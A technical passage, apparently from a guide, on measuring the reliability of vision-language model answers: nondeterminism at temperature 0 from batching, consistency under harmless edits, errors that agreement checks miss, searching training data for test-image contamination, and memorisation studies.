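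The operations a language model uses to write an answer generally give the same result when repeated on the same chip. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post by Horace He, shows this with a matrix multiplication that gave exactly the same result 1,000 times in a row. Many people think the answers vary because graphics chips do many calculations in parallel and may finish them in a different order each time, but the post shows that this explanation is mostly wrong.

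He traced the variation to batching. To save time, a server processes several users' requests together, and the software splits up long sums according to the number of requests in the batch. If the same request is batched with three others at noon and with thirty a minute later, the software may add the same numbers in a different order. This changes only the rounding, which the user can neither see nor control, and no information passes between users' requests.

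This can change the answer only when the top candidate words have nearly equal scores, so that the last digits determine which word ranks highest. Once the two answers differ by a word, each continues from its own wording.

To see how often this happens, Horace He sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large Qwen3 model 1,000 times at temperature 0, generating 1,000 tokens each time. The runs produced 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

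Those eight runs can account for at most eight of the 80 texts, so at least 72 came from ties later in the answer among the other 992 runs. Rounding has more chances to change a long answer, so a detailed description of a picture is likely to vary more at temperature 0 than a one-word answer about it. The 80 texts also don't necessarily give 80 different accounts of Feynman's life. The first split, for example, was harmless because Queens is part of New York City.

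He then replaced the standard code with batch-invariant code, which adds the numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. All 1,000 answers were identical. This is strong evidence for the explanation, because changing the suspected cause removed the variation.

The Feynman test used only text, but a vision-language model performs the same kinds of sums on its image tokens, so batching should affect it too. In the closest test with pictures, Kisel and colleagues sent 625 photographs to GPT-4o 31 times at temperature 0. Its accuracy averaged 74.69%, with a 95% confidence interval of ±0.19 points. If that interval refers to the average of the 31 runs, a single run typically differed from the average by about half a point, or three photographs. More answers than that may have changed, since gains and losses cancel out.

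Kisel and colleagues ran three models themselves (LLaVA-OneVision, InternVL3.5 and Qwen3-VL) and got the same results every time. This fits the batching explanation, because researchers who control the server can send the same requests in the same groups. It isn't proof, since GPT-4o is a different model and OpenAI may have varied other things, but it shows that variation at temperature 0 isn't inherent to vision-language models.

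Batching doesn't explain all of the variation. Nicholson ran Llama 3.1 8B locally with one request at a time and fixed random seeds, and still got two or three different texts for a typical prompt at temperature 0. Hardware is also worth checking when moving between machines, because *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that the number and version of the graphics chips can change answers. The effect was especially strong in reasoning models, where a rounding difference in an early token can lead to a different chain of thought and sometimes a different result.

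People who run their own models can remove the batch effect, but doing so slows the models down. In He's test, a server that normally took 26 seconds to answer 1,000 requests took 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version and 42 with an improved one. SGLang, a widely used program for running models, has since adopted the method, according to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025). Users of commercial services generally can't remove the effect. Anthropic warns in its documentation that results at temperature 0 "will not be fully deterministic", as quoted in *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026). For these services, an investigator should treat the variation that remains at temperature 0 as a baseline and subtract it before attributing changes to anything else.

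### Changes that should not matter

A slight change to a request may change the answer, even if the model always answers identical requests the same way. Someone who takes a new screenshot of the Obama photograph, or asks "What's funny here?" instead of "Why are they laughing?", would expect much the same explanation.

An early test of this kind compared such changes with plain repetition. Chou, Chandhok and colleagues (2024), in *MM-R3*, gave nine models three tasks:

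- **Rephrased questions.** GPT-3.5 wrote three new versions of each question about a picture, which gave 3,516 questions for 760 pictures.
- **Restyled pictures.** Software redrew 1,332 indoor and outdoor scenes in four styles, including a mosaic and a greyscale version, and the models described each place in two sentences.
- **Masked objects.** The researchers hid an object in each of 1,500 photographs behind lines, a shape or a patch of colour, and the models had to guess what it was. Each photograph appeared with three different masks.

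They also sent each model identical queries four times. They compared the meanings of the answers automatically and counted two answers as consistent if their similarity was above 0.7. In the table, the first figure in each pair is the percentage consistency for identical queries and the second is for altered ones.

| Model | Rephrased questions | Restyled pictures | Masked objects |
|---|---|---|---|
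| GPT-4o | 85.4 → 60.9 | 96.7 → 79.6 | 59.7 → 49.5 |
| Gemini | 86.8 → 58.3 | 75.9 → 53.4 | 68.1 → 45.2 |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 93.3 → 55.3 | 77.3 → 23.1 | 75.7 → 30.7 |
| LLaVA 1.5M | 100 → 48.5 | 100 → 50.1 | 100 → 68.0 |
| BLIP-2 | 100 → 48.2 | 100 → 38.4 | 100 → 82.4 |

Interpreting the inconsistency on rephrased questions requires knowing the inconsistency on identical ones. GPT-4o's answers were inconsistent 39% of the time when questions were rephrased and 15% of the time when they were identical, so rephrasing added about 25 points. LLaVA and BLIP-2 ran at temperature 0 and always gave the same answer to the same question. Someone who had only repeated identical questions would have thought them the most stable models in the test, yet more than half of their answers to rephrased questions disagreed.

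Some of the changes in the answers were reasonable. People who checked samples of 300 judged that 93% of the rephrasings and 86% of the restyled pictures kept the original meaning, so the rest may have deserved a different answer. One question asked what some vessels were made of, and a rephrased version began "Can you identify the material". Several models answered "yes", which is unhelpful but not a misreading of the picture. A model that describes "a mosaic of a church" in one run and "a grey photograph of a church" in another may also get a low similarity score without making a mistake.

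On a sample of 100 photographs with masked objects, people reached 95% consistency, so the type of mask had little effect on their answers, but they named the object correctly only 66% of the time. Ranking the models by consistency on this task would put BLIP-2 first, though it named just 28% of the objects correctly. Gemini was much less consistent but was right 55% of the time.

These models are now old, and their percentages are a poor guide to current models. But models are probably still sensitive to small changes, since even the best ones in *Humanity's First Exam* scored lower when they had to answer every variant of a question correctly in repeated attempts.

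The most useful part of MM-R3 is its design, which works for any model and any harmless change. For a photograph, an investigator could crop a few pixels from one edge, shift the picture slightly or save it with stronger compression. Even a tiny crop can change every patch. If a model uses 32-pixel patches, cutting 16 pixels off the left edge puts each new vertical patch boundary in the middle of an old patch. The toe on the scale, once inside a single patch, might now lie across two.

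A sound test would send the original picture ten times and ten slightly cropped versions once each. If the model mentions the foot in nine of the ten repeats but only four of the crops, the crop probably matters. If it mentions the foot in about half of both, the crops have added nothing to the existing variation. The investigator also has to look at each crop, because removing part of the scale is not a harmless change.

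### What each fix achieves

Sending the same file at the same size makes runs comparable, but it improves the answers only if the earlier size obscured a detail, as when the toe shrinks to a few pixels. Batch-invariant code lets other people reproduce the answers, including wrong ones such as a false birthplace for Feynman.

Setting the temperature to 0 removes the random draw, which can raise or lower accuracy. Didenko and colleagues cite Miller's warning that lowering the temperature may replace random variation with bias, an error that repeated runs cannot average out. A majority vote over several runs has a similar effect. The table below shows this for the two hypothetical models from the discussion of pass^k, both of which average 70% accuracy. It assumes yes-or-no questions, one-word answers and independent runs.

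| | Every item right 70% of the time | Half always right, half right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| One run | 70% | 70% |
| Majority of 5 runs | 84% | 66% |
| Majority of 25 runs | 98% | 58% |
| Temperature 0 | 100% | 50% |

The first model is always more likely to give the right answer than a wrong one, so voting selects the right answer. With the second model, voting consistently gives the wrong answer on half of the items. Both models become more stable, so a user who looked only at stability would think both had improved. Before relying on a vote, an investigator therefore needs to check, using pictures with known answers, whether the most frequent answer is usually right.

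Developers can also train a model to be less sensitive to harmless changes. Chou and colleagues inserted a small trainable network between the parts of BLIP-2 and LLaVA and left the rest of each model unchanged. Average consistency across their three tasks rose by 5.7 points for BLIP-2 and 12.5 for LLaVA. On rephrased questions, accuracy improved only slightly, so the answers mostly became more consistent rather than more correct.

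### Errors that agreement cannot reveal

If a model makes the same mistake every time, its answers will agree. In *Consistency Has a Computable Blind Spot*, Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) worked out which mistakes a given check will miss. They used charts because a program can redraw a chart in a new style without changing its data, or change the data and calculate how the right answer should change.

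Suppose a bar in a chart stands for 50 and a model reads it as 60. The model may be multiplying every value by 1.2 or adding 10 to every value. Redrawing the chart in other colours exposes neither error, since the model still answers 60. If the investigator redraws the bar at 100, a model that multiplies should double its answer to 120, while one that adds 10 should raise its answer by 50, to 110.

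| The model's error | Bar doubled, 120 expected | 50 added, 110 expected |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplies by 1.2 | Answers 120, so the error stays hidden | Answers 120, which exposes the error |
| Adds 10 | Answers 110, which exposes the error | Answers 110, so the error stays hidden |

Neither test needs the correct value, because each compares the model's new answer with its own earlier one. The general rule is that a check misses an error $e$ when the error and the expected change $\varphi$ can be applied in either order with the same result:

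$$e(\varphi(a)) = \varphi(e(a))$$

Here $a$ is the true answer. Changing only the style should leave the answer the same, so $\varphi(a) = a$ and the equation holds for every error that doesn't depend on style. Testing more styles can't reveal these errors. For errors of the form $e(a) = \alpha a + \beta$, multiplying the data by $c$ leaves a discrepancy of $\beta(1-c)$, and adding $\delta$ leaves one of $\delta(\alpha-1)$. Both are zero only if $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$, which means that the model reads the chart correctly. Together, the two edits therefore expose every error of this form, provided that the discrepancy exceeds the investigator's tolerance.

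Khanbayov and Kurban tested the idea on 900 charts with Qwen2.5-VL-7B. In 97 cases the model gave a wrong answer that stayed mostly the same across eight styles. They compared ways of detecting these errors, setting each method so that it wrongly flagged 14% of correct answers. Checking for agreement across styles caught none, because they had selected the errors for that agreement. Checking for agreement across eight sampled answers caught 23.1%, though they measured this on only 39 of the cases. Editing the data caught 53.6%.

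The edits together missed more than a quarter of the 97 errors. In a separate set of 200 wrong answers that the researchers sorted by hand, the edits exposed 92.1% of the errors in reading values but only 29.8% of the errors in which a model confused labels. One reason is that swapping labels A and B cannot expose a model that always mistakes A for B and B for A.

Moving all the labels round in a circle works better than a swap. On 150 charts with six categories, it caught 66 label errors, while a swap caught eight. Khanbayov and Kurban present this eightfold gain as a match for their theory. But the theory predicts that a swap leaves eight times as many kinds of error undetectable, not that it catches an eighth as many errors, so the match looks like a coincidence.

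Agreement is still worth measuring. When Khanbayov and Kurban compared right answers with wrong ones, the right answer had the higher agreement across styles in about 79% of pairs, counting ties as half. Combining agreement with the edits raised this to 91%. Agreement can therefore help separate more trustworthy answers from less trustworthy ones, but it can't prove that any single answer is right.

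The rule also applies to edited photographs, although the method itself needs the data behind a picture, which a photograph doesn't have. If a model always counts one mirror too few, it will report two in the Obama photograph, which has three. If a fourth were added with an image editor, the model would report three, and the increase of one would make its counting seem correct. Placing two copies side by side would expose the error, because the model would report five mirrors, which isn't twice its first answer of two.

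## Searching the training data for the picture and its caption

When a model's training data are public, an investigator can check whether they include the Obama photograph and an explanation of its joke.

### Kinds of overlap

*Data Leakage in Visual Datasets* (Ramos, Ramos and Garcia, 2025) classifies overlap by what the training data contain, how close the copy is and where it comes from. The data may contain the test picture alone or with its label or caption. The copy may be exact, or it may be a cropped, resized or compressed version. It may come from the training part of the same dataset as the test picture, or from another dataset.

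Their scheme covers pictures, but the training data may also hold the text alone, such as Karpathy's post without the photograph. The text paired with a picture matters too. The Obama photograph circulates both with its caption and with Karpathy's list. The caption mentions the toe on the scale, so training on that pair could teach a model about the prank as well as the date. The list adds details such as the three mirrors and why a foot on the scale makes the reading too high.

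### The procedure

A search for a picture in an open dataset has five steps:

1. Run the test picture and all the training pictures through the same image encoder, which turns each one into a vector.
2. Find the training pictures whose vectors are closest to the test picture's, usually by cosine similarity, the measure that also serves to compare descriptions.
3. Keep the matches above a chosen threshold.
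4. Look at each match and discard those that are different pictures of similar things.
5. Read the text that comes with each remaining match and compare it with the caption.

In symbols, the first three steps flag a test picture $q$ if

$$\max_{x \in T}\ \text{similarity}\big(e(q),\, e(x)\big) \ge \tau$$

where $T$ is the set of training pictures, $e$ is the encoder and $\tau$ is the threshold.

The second step can miss matches because it relies on an index. LAION-400M, an open collection of web pictures with their alt text, has about 407 million entries, so software builds an index to find likely neighbours quickly instead of comparing every pair. Ramos and colleagues got poor results from a single index for all of LAION, so they built a separate one for each block of a million pictures. They also found that LAION's ready-made vectors didn't quite match the ones they computed themselves,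 and had to change how they resized the test pictures. Before trusting a search that finds nothing, an investigator should therefore check that it can find slightly cropped copies of pictures known to be in the collection.

For the fifth step, software can compare the texts first. *Do learned image captioning metrics generalize?* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) counts two captions as the same if they are identical apart from capitals and punctuation, or if more than 90% of their characters match. This rule catches a change from "a" to "the" but not a paraphrase, so a person still has to read the text beside the matched picture. A separate text search is necessary because a caption or explanation may appear in the data without the picture. For the Obama photograph, one could search for documents that contain both "Nicholson" and "scale".

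### What each way of matching misses

Encoders are only one way to compare pictures. The alternatives range from a checksum of the file to models built specifically to find copies.

| Method | What it compares | Copies it misses | Pictures it may match wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| File hash | Every byte of the file | The same picture saved again in any way | Practically none |
| Pixel hash | The exact colour of every pixel | Resized or recompressed copies | Practically none |
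| Perceptual hash | The coarse pattern of light and dark | Mirrored, heavily cropped, recoloured or watermarked copies | Simple pictures with the same layout |
| CLIP embedding | What the picture shows | Most altered copies, if the threshold is strict | Different photographs of the same subject |
| Copy-detection descriptor | Features that tend to survive editing | Some copies of hand drawings | Charts made from the same template |

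The last two rows differ because the encoders are trained differently. CLIP learns to match pictures with captions, so two photographs that would suit the same caption tend to get similar vectors. Pizzi, Dutta Roy and colleagues (2022), in *A Self-Supervised Descriptor for Image Copy Detection*, built an encoder called SSCD to keep different pictures apart while still recognising edited copies. On a copy-detection test it beat SimCLR, a method for learning general-purpose image features, by 48 points. According to *MONET* (2026), which describes an open collection of pictures, SSCD also recognises many edited copies that perceptual hashes miss, including those with mirroring, large crops, watermarks or replaced backgrounds.

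The right threshold depends on the kind of picture. SSCD's developers recommend 0.75, and about nine in ten matches at that threshold in their test were real copies. But when MONET's developers used it, charts with completely different titles and data scored 0.91 and 0.92. Wiedmann, Zohar and colleagues (2025) chose 0.95 for *FineVision* after trying several values by hand. They still found charts with different numbers scoring just above 0.95, and hand drawings that should have matched scoring just below it.

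To test their thresholds, Ramos and colleagues altered 5,000 photographs from Flickr30k, a set of 31,783 captioned pictures, and searched for the originals with CLIP embeddings. At 0.98, their threshold for exact copies, the search found all the unaltered pictures but only 8% of the altered ones. At 0.95, their threshold for near copies, it found 16% of the altered ones. These averages include harsh changes such as inverted colours and rotation by 135 degrees, so the search would be more likely to find a lightly cropped copy, but it would still miss many near copies.

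They accepted this to avoid false matches. At 0.95, the false-match rate was at most about 2 in 10 million comparisons. Searching for 5,000 pictures among 31,783 takes about 159 million comparisons, which would produce roughly 33 false matches at that rate. In LAION, the same rate would produce about 85 false matches for every test picture. The real rate there must be far lower, because most test pictures had no match at all, but an error rate that is negligible in a small collection can still produce many false matches in a large one.

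People need to check proposed matches by eye. In *Aligning Forest and Trees in Images & Long Captions* (Woo, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a copy-detection model proposed 1,195 matches between test and training pictures, but people confirmed only 15. Medical scans of the same body part look alike, and near matches in *Measuring Pretraining Contamination in Public Medical Vision-Language Benchmarks* (2026) turned out to show different patients.

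### How much overlap searches have found

Ramos and colleagues searched 20 parts of seven well-known datasets and found overlap in every dataset. Some of the overlap was between the training and test parts of the same dataset, which the makers could have prevented. In ImageNet, for example, about 1.5% of the test pictures had an exact copy in the training part and another 2% had a near copy.

The highest rates came from comparing test sets with LAION. Exact copies made up at most about 3% of any test set, and near copies between 1.1% and 7.9%. Together they came to 10.7% for OpenImages, 9.6% for TextCaps (whose pictures come from OpenImages), 4.6% each for ImageNet and COCO, and 1.8% for Flickr30k.

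These figures could be too low, because the strict thresholds miss many altered copies, or too high, because many of the "near-identical" matches are different photographs of the same person or object in another pose.

Other searches have found overlap ranging from none to nearly three quarters. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) reports one of the earliest, a search of CLIP's training data. Its highest rate was for Country211, a test of recognising the country in a photograph. Tran, Nguyen and Pham (2026), in *ViCLIP-OT*, searched a set of Vietnamese captioned pictures before using it to train a model, and found by far the highest rate in the table.

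| Test pictures | Searched in | Method | Test pictures with a match |
|---|---|---|---|
| KTVIC, daily life in Vietnam | 9,088 pictures from UIT-OpenViIC | SSCD, threshold 0.8 | 71.9% (401 of 558) |
| Crossmodal-3600, photographs from many countries | The same 9,088 pictures | SSCD, threshold 0.8 | None of 3,600 |
| Country211 | CLIP's training data | A purpose-built duplicate detector | 21.5% |
| OpenImages | LAION, 407 million pictures | CLIP embeddings, threshold 0.95 | 10.7% |
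| Six sets with long captions | 26.9 million web pictures | Copy-detection model, then inspection by eye | 0.06% (15 of 25,417) |

The origin of the pictures matters much more than the size of the collection. The smallest collection has the highest rate. Most of UIT-OpenViIC's pictures came from Google and Bing searches with Vietnamese keywords. KTVIC also shows everyday scenes in Vietnam, so both sets probably drew on many of the same web photographs. Crossmodal-3600 has 100 photographs for each of 36 languages, chosen from the regions where people speak it, and none of those photographs turned up in UIT-OpenViIC's training set.

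Datasets can also inherit pictures from each other. *A Dataset-Centric Benchmark of Deep Learning Methods for Grape Leaf Disease Classification* (2026) used pixel hashes to show that one popular set of leaf photographs was entirely contained in another. The overlap explains part of the near-perfect accuracy of models trained on one and tested on the other. *MMATR-X* (2026), which concerns aerial and satellite images, traced 160 overlapping pictures to an older dataset that had duplicates across its training and test parts. Two newer datasets kept that split and so inherited the duplicates.

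Published rates based on unchecked matches are hard to compare with those based on inspected ones. If Woo and colleagues had counted all 1,195 proposed matches, and each had involved a different test picture, their rate would have been 4.7%, close to what Ramos and colleagues reported for ImageNet and COCO.

Rates can also differ in what they are a share of. Wiedmann and colleagues compared FineVision, their collection of 17.3 million training pictures, with 66 test sets. They found matches for 1.02% of the pictures, against 2.15% to 3.05% in three older collections. These are shares of the training pictures, so we can't tell from them what fraction of any test was compromised. FineVision had the lowest rate but the most matches because it is much larger than the others. Its 1.02% is about 176,000 pictures, while the 3.05% in The Cauldron, a collection of 2 million, is about 61,000.

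Zhang and colleagues studied collections of human ratings for how well a caption fits a picture. One collection's training set contained 68.4% of the ratings in another collection's test set, but only 32% of that test set's picture-caption pairs, because the shared pairs had more ratings each than the rest.

### What overlap does to test scores

CLIP's developers estimated the effect of overlap by comparing a model's accuracy on a whole test with its accuracy on the "clean" pictures, those without a match. If a fraction $f$ of the pictures overlap, then

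$$\text{accuracy}_{\text{all}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{clean}} = f\,\big(\text{accuracy}_{\text{overlap}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{clean}}\big)$$

The left side is how much overlap may have raised the score. It is small whenever $f$ is small, even if the model does far better on the overlapping pictures.

For CLIP, the difference was rarely more than 0.1 points. The largest was 0.6 points on Birdsnap, a test of recognising bird species, where 12.1% of the pictures overlapped. By the formula, accuracy on those pictures was about 5 points higher than on the clean ones. On Country211, overlap raised the score by only 0.2 points, so accuracy was about 1 point higher on the overlapping pictures, possibly because the text beside a web photograph often doesn't name the country, and a copy of the photograph would then not reveal the answer.

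Ramos and colleagues found a larger gap when they tested OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP trained on LAION, on 50,000 ImageNet pictures. Its accuracy was 67.7% on the 2,281 pictures with a near copy in LAION and 53.5% on those without one. The pictures with near copies made up only 4.6% of the test, so they raised the overall score by just 0.6 points. For an investigator interested in one photograph, the 14-point gap matters more than the small change in the average.

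The copies may not have caused the gap, because pictures with near matches on the web may show common things in typical poses, which are easier to recognise anyway. Ramos and colleagues also tested randomly chosen pictures, but these don't control for how typical a picture is. If exposure to copies caused the gap, exact copies should help at least as much as near ones, but accuracy was only 60.2% on the 271 pictures with an exact copy. The sampling error with so few pictures is about 3 points, too small to explain the difference.

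In a separate test, OpenCLIP had to find the right caption for a Flickr30k picture among 31,783 captions. It ranked the right caption first for 45.6% of the pictures with an exact copy in LAION and 36.0% of those without one. For pictures with a near copy, the advantage was 1.9 points, which is less than the variation between random samples of pictures.

Overlap can also lower scores. Ramos and colleagues looked at 789 ImageNet test pictures that had an exact copy in ImageNet's training data. ResNet-50, an older image classifier, was right on only 30% of them, compared with 80% on the whole test, because 778 of the pictures had one label in training and another in the test. It was right on all 11 pictures with matching labels and on 29% of the other 778. A picture with two labels may be ambiguous, so some mistakes would be likely even without overlap, but choosing between the two labels at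 random should give about 50%. The classifier appears to have learned labels from the training copies that counted as wrong on the test.

Removing the overlapping pictures from the training data and retraining the model is a more direct test, but it takes more computation. Wiedmann and colleagues did this with a small vision-language model. Its average score over 11 tests fell by 1.6 points with FineVision and by 2.7 to 3.7 points with the older collections. Some of the drop may have had other causes, because their threshold also flags charts that share a template with a test chart but contain different numbers, and training on such charts is a legitimate way to learn to read them. The model also used a ready-made image encoder whose own training data they did not search.

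To control for this problem, Zhang and colleagues retrained Pearl, a model that predicts how people would rate a caption, with and without the samples it shared with a test. Training on the shared samples raised its score by 6.4 points on those samples and by 1.2 points on pictures it had never seen, on a scale where 100 means complete agreement with people's ranking of the captions. When the researchers instead removed an equal number of similar samples and kept the shared ones, the advantage on the shared samples remained, so it didn't come simply from having more training data.

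They also separated shared pairs from cases where only the picture was shared. Without the lowest-rated captions, which are too easy to be informative, Pearl gained 6.9 points on shared pairs, 2.6 on shared pictures with new captions and 2.2 on unseen pictures. Sharing only the picture made no measurable difference, although an effect of a few points is still possible. A second model, DENEB, gained less than a point from shared pairs. Overlap therefore affects some models much more than others, and the size of the effect can't be predicted by counting duplicates.

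### What a match or a failed search shows

A match shows that the picture was available in the data, but not that the model remembers it. The model may not have trained on it. Large collections often consist of web addresses, and the pictures at those addresses disappear over time. Ramos and colleagues could download only about 2.9 million of the 3.3 million pictures in one collection. Two teams that use the same collection in different years may therefore train on different pictures. Developers may also filter out more pictures before training.

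A failed search is often weak evidence too. Suppose an investigator thinks there is a probability $p$ that a copy is somewhere in the training data. Let $c$ be the chance that such a copy is in the part they can search, and $s$ the chance that the search finds it if it is there. If the search finds nothing, the probability becomes

$$P(\text{copy} \mid \text{no match}) = \frac{p\,(1-cs)}{1-p\,cs}$$

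If $p = 50\%$, all the data are open and the method never misses a copy, the probability drops to zero. If only half the data are open, it drops to 33%. If all the data are open but the copy has been altered and the method finds only 16% of altered copies, as in the Flickr30k test at 0.95, it drops only to 46%.

The searchable part of the training data may be small when another company trained the encoder, as with MiMo-VL. Rewritten captions can also make a search fail. Woo and colleagues trained on web pictures that several other models had recaptioned. Searching a collection like this for the original caption of the Obama photograph could find nothing, even if a rewritten caption explained the joke. Searching for the picture and reading its accompanying text avoids this problem if the published collection includes the rewritten captions.

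### Substitutes when the data are closed

The training data for most leading models isn't public, so an investigator has to check instead whether the picture and its explanation were on the web before the model was trained. In a reverse image search, the investigator uploads the picture to a search engine, which returns web pages that contain the same picture or similar ones. The investigator then reads the text on those pages and notes the earliest date for each. It is also worth searching with a cropped version of the picture and, separately, for distinctive phrases from the model's answer.

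For the Obama photograph, such a search should find the caption and copies of Karpathy's post. This makes it plausible that a model trained on both, but a search engine's index differs from a developer's training data. A site may have blocked the developer's crawler, or the developer may have filtered the page out. If the search finds nothing, the picture may still have been in the training data, taken from a page that has since disappeared or from a licensed collection that search engines can't index.

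Dates can give stronger evidence. Many developers publish a cutoff date, and the training data should contain little or nothing from after it. A photograph taken after the last data was added can't have been in the training data. Ramos and colleagues note that the only test sets CLIP's developers found to have no overlap with its training data were synthetic or created after its cutoff. The Obama photograph dates from 2010 and Karpathy's post from 2012, so their dates can't rule out either one for current models.

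The relevant date is when the picture first became available to the developer. The page where the investigator found it may carry a later copy, so that page's date can be too late. A published cutoff may also apply only to the first stage of training, while later stages use newer material. If an app lets the model search the web while it answers, the investigator has to turn this feature off, because the model can find explanations published after it was trained.

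The safest choice is a new, unpublished photograph. An investigator could photograph a friend being weighed while someone else secretly puts a foot on the scale. The model can't have seen that photograph or its caption, though it may still have learned how the joke works from Karpathy's post.

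## Whether a caption seen in training is remembered

A search can show that a model's training data contained the Obama photograph and its caption, but the model may have retained little of either. The most direct test would be to retrain the model without them and see how its answers change.

### Comparing models trained with and without the pair

*Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (2021) makes this comparison the definition of memorisation. The paper deals with text, but the definition carries over to a picture $x$ with a caption $y$. Let $M(f)$ measure how well a model $f$ does on the pair, for example the probability it gives the caption, or how often its descriptions mention a certain detail. Then

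$$\text{mem}(x,y) = \mathbb{E}\big[M(f) \mid (x,y) \text{ in training}\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[M(f) \mid (x,y) \text{ not in training}\big]$$

Each term is an average over several models, because training involves chance, such as the order of the examples.

Suppose models trained on the Obama pair mention "9 August 2010" in 30% of their descriptions and models trained without it never do. The score for the date is the difference, 0.30. If the first group mentions Obama's foot 60% of the time and the second group 55%, the score for the foot is 0.05, because the models could nearly always get that detail from the picture and their general knowledge. A single answer can therefore contain a memorised date and an explanation of the joke that depends very little on the caption.

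*TRAP* (2026), a study of private information in language models, calls models trained without the example "the cleanest reference". These models and the ones trained with the example learn from the same kind of data, so comparing them cancels out anything they would have learned anyway. Without a reference model, an investigator has to guess how well general knowledge alone would have let the model describe the picture.

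The definition can mislead when a picture is popular. If the training data contain a hundred copies of the Obama photograph, removing one changes almost nothing, so both groups of models might reproduce the caption and the score would still be close to zero. The investigator has to search thoroughly and remove every copy, including near-duplicates and pages that contain only the caption.

The main obstacle is the computation needed to train the models. Researchers can avoid retraining for every example by training a set of models on random subsets of the data and, for each example, comparing the models that received it with those that didn't. Even so, *Undesirable Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024) describes a study of this kind that took 400 models. A version that needs less computation compares one model trained with the example and one trained without it. *TRAP* shows that this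 gives the right answer on average if a coin flip decides which model gets the example, but a single comparison also picks up any accidental difference between the two models.

Outsiders can rarely run even the cheap version on a leading model, because they don't have the data or the training code and a second training run would cost too much.

### Why one exposure usually leaves little trace

Training adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, in small steps. Each step averages over a batch of $B$ examples:

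$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta - \frac{\eta}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\nabla \ell_i(\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights, $\ell_i$ is the error on example $i$ and $\eta$ sets the size of the step. *Understanding the Fine-Grained Knowledge Capabilities of Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a typical case, the first training stage of the open model LLaVA, which makes one pass over a set of web captions in batches of 256. The captions average 9.8 words, and one reads "front panel bracket cover for suzuki". Each image-caption pair contributes 1/256 of a single step, and later steps can undo its effect, but changes that many pairs share, such as linking the look of a mirror to the word "mirror", add up.

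The best measurements of how repetition in training affects memorisation come from text. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) planted passages, biographies and test questions in the training data of language models. They chose at random whether each text appeared 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times, so the texts left out serve as the baseline.

Seeing a single copy in training raised some models' accuracy on three sets of test questions, so a model can retain something from one exposure. A model with 8 billion parameters (weights) gave a Wikipedia passage a measurably higher probability after four copies, but the researchers detected word-for-word recall only from 16 copies. After 16 copies of a biography, the same model could almost always fill in a missing personal detail if the prompt contained the rest of the biography, but it did much worse when the prompt gave only the person's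 name.

Memorisation depends on the number of copies relative to the amount of other text. Models trained on 500 billion tokens memorised less than models trained on 100 billion with the same planted texts. If only this ratio mattered, 16 copies in 100 billion tokens would correspond to 2,400 copies in 15 trillion, the amount used for Meta's Llama 3. That is a long extrapolation from two sizes of training set, and increasing model size has the opposite effect to adding text. The 8-billion-parameter models memorised more than the 1-billion-parameter ones at every number of copies.

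When a text appears in training also affects whether the model remembers it. Wei and colleagues found that the final model had forgotten texts planted only in the first quarter of training, but it remembered texts planted only in the last quarter better than texts whose copies were spread over the whole run. Vision-language models usually train on text alone first and on pictures with text later, so a copy of Karpathy's list in the later stages is probably more likely to be remembered than one in the early text data.

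Even if developers reword a caption before training, a model can still learn facts from it. In tests with biographies, models trained on many paraphrases could still answer questions about the person. When there were many copies, the larger model did even better from a name alone if it had been trained on paraphrases rather than exact copies.

### Objects that the caption leaves out

Jayaraman, Guo and Chaudhuri (2024), in *Déjà Vu Memorization in Vision-Language Models*, ran the two-model comparison on OpenCLIP, the open version of CLIP. CLIP can't write captions, so they tested what it had stored indirectly. A caption rarely mentions every object in its picture. If a model can recover the unmentioned objects from the caption and a reference model can't, the first model has probably retained something about that picture.

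They trained two models on separate sets of pairs drawn at random from the same sources. For each pair in the first model's training data, the test then has four steps:

1. Each model turns the caption into a vector.
2. Each model finds the pictures closest to that vector in a public collection that neither model trained on.
3. Software lists the objects in those pictures and checks how many of them also appear in the original picture.
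4. The researchers compare the two models' results.

The software found 11 kinds of object in the picture captioned "A group of birds sitting on a wooden platform". The model trained on that picture and caption chose public pictures that contained seven of those kinds, while the reference model chose pictures that contained one. The researchers picked this case as an illustration, so it is weak evidence of the typical effect.

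For the whole training set, they counted the pairs on which each model did better:

$$\text{gap} = \frac{\#\{\text{target model better}\} - \#\{\text{reference model better}\}}{\#\{\text{pairs}\}}$$

"Better" in the table below means a larger share of the objects in the retrieved pictures also appeared in the original. ImageNet and LAION are the two public collections searched, and the accuracy is for naming the main object in ImageNet pictures.

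| Web pairs in training | Accuracy | Gap, searching ImageNet | Gap, searching LAION |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 5.5% | 15.8% | 26.8% |
| 10 million | 25.2% | 9.1% | 15.9% |
| 50 million | 56.1% | 3.8% | 5.9% |

Memorisation declines as the training set grows, as it did with text. If there were no ties, a gap of 9.1% would mean that the target model did better on about 55% of its pairs and the reference model on about 45%. It doesn't mean that the target model memorised 9.1% of its pairs. For most single pairs, the result would be little better than chance. The effect is uneven, however. Among the ten captions closest to some public picture, the share of objects recovered could differ between the models by more than 30 points.

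These models made 200 passes over their training data, compared with one in the LLaVA example. With the medium-sized training set, stopping after 20 passes lowered the gap only from 9.1% to 8.2%, so most of the memorisation had happened by then. On a second measure, the share of the original picture's objects that turned up, the gap fell more, from 9.2% to 5.8%.

Hiding a random 30% of each caption's tokens during training worked much better, cutting the gap from 9.1% to 3.4% while lowering accuracy only from 25.2% to 24.1%. This is probably because the model rarely gets the same wording twice, so it can't tie a picture to one exact string. Hiding half the tokens lowered the gap only slightly further, to 3.0%, and reduced accuracy to 20.3%.

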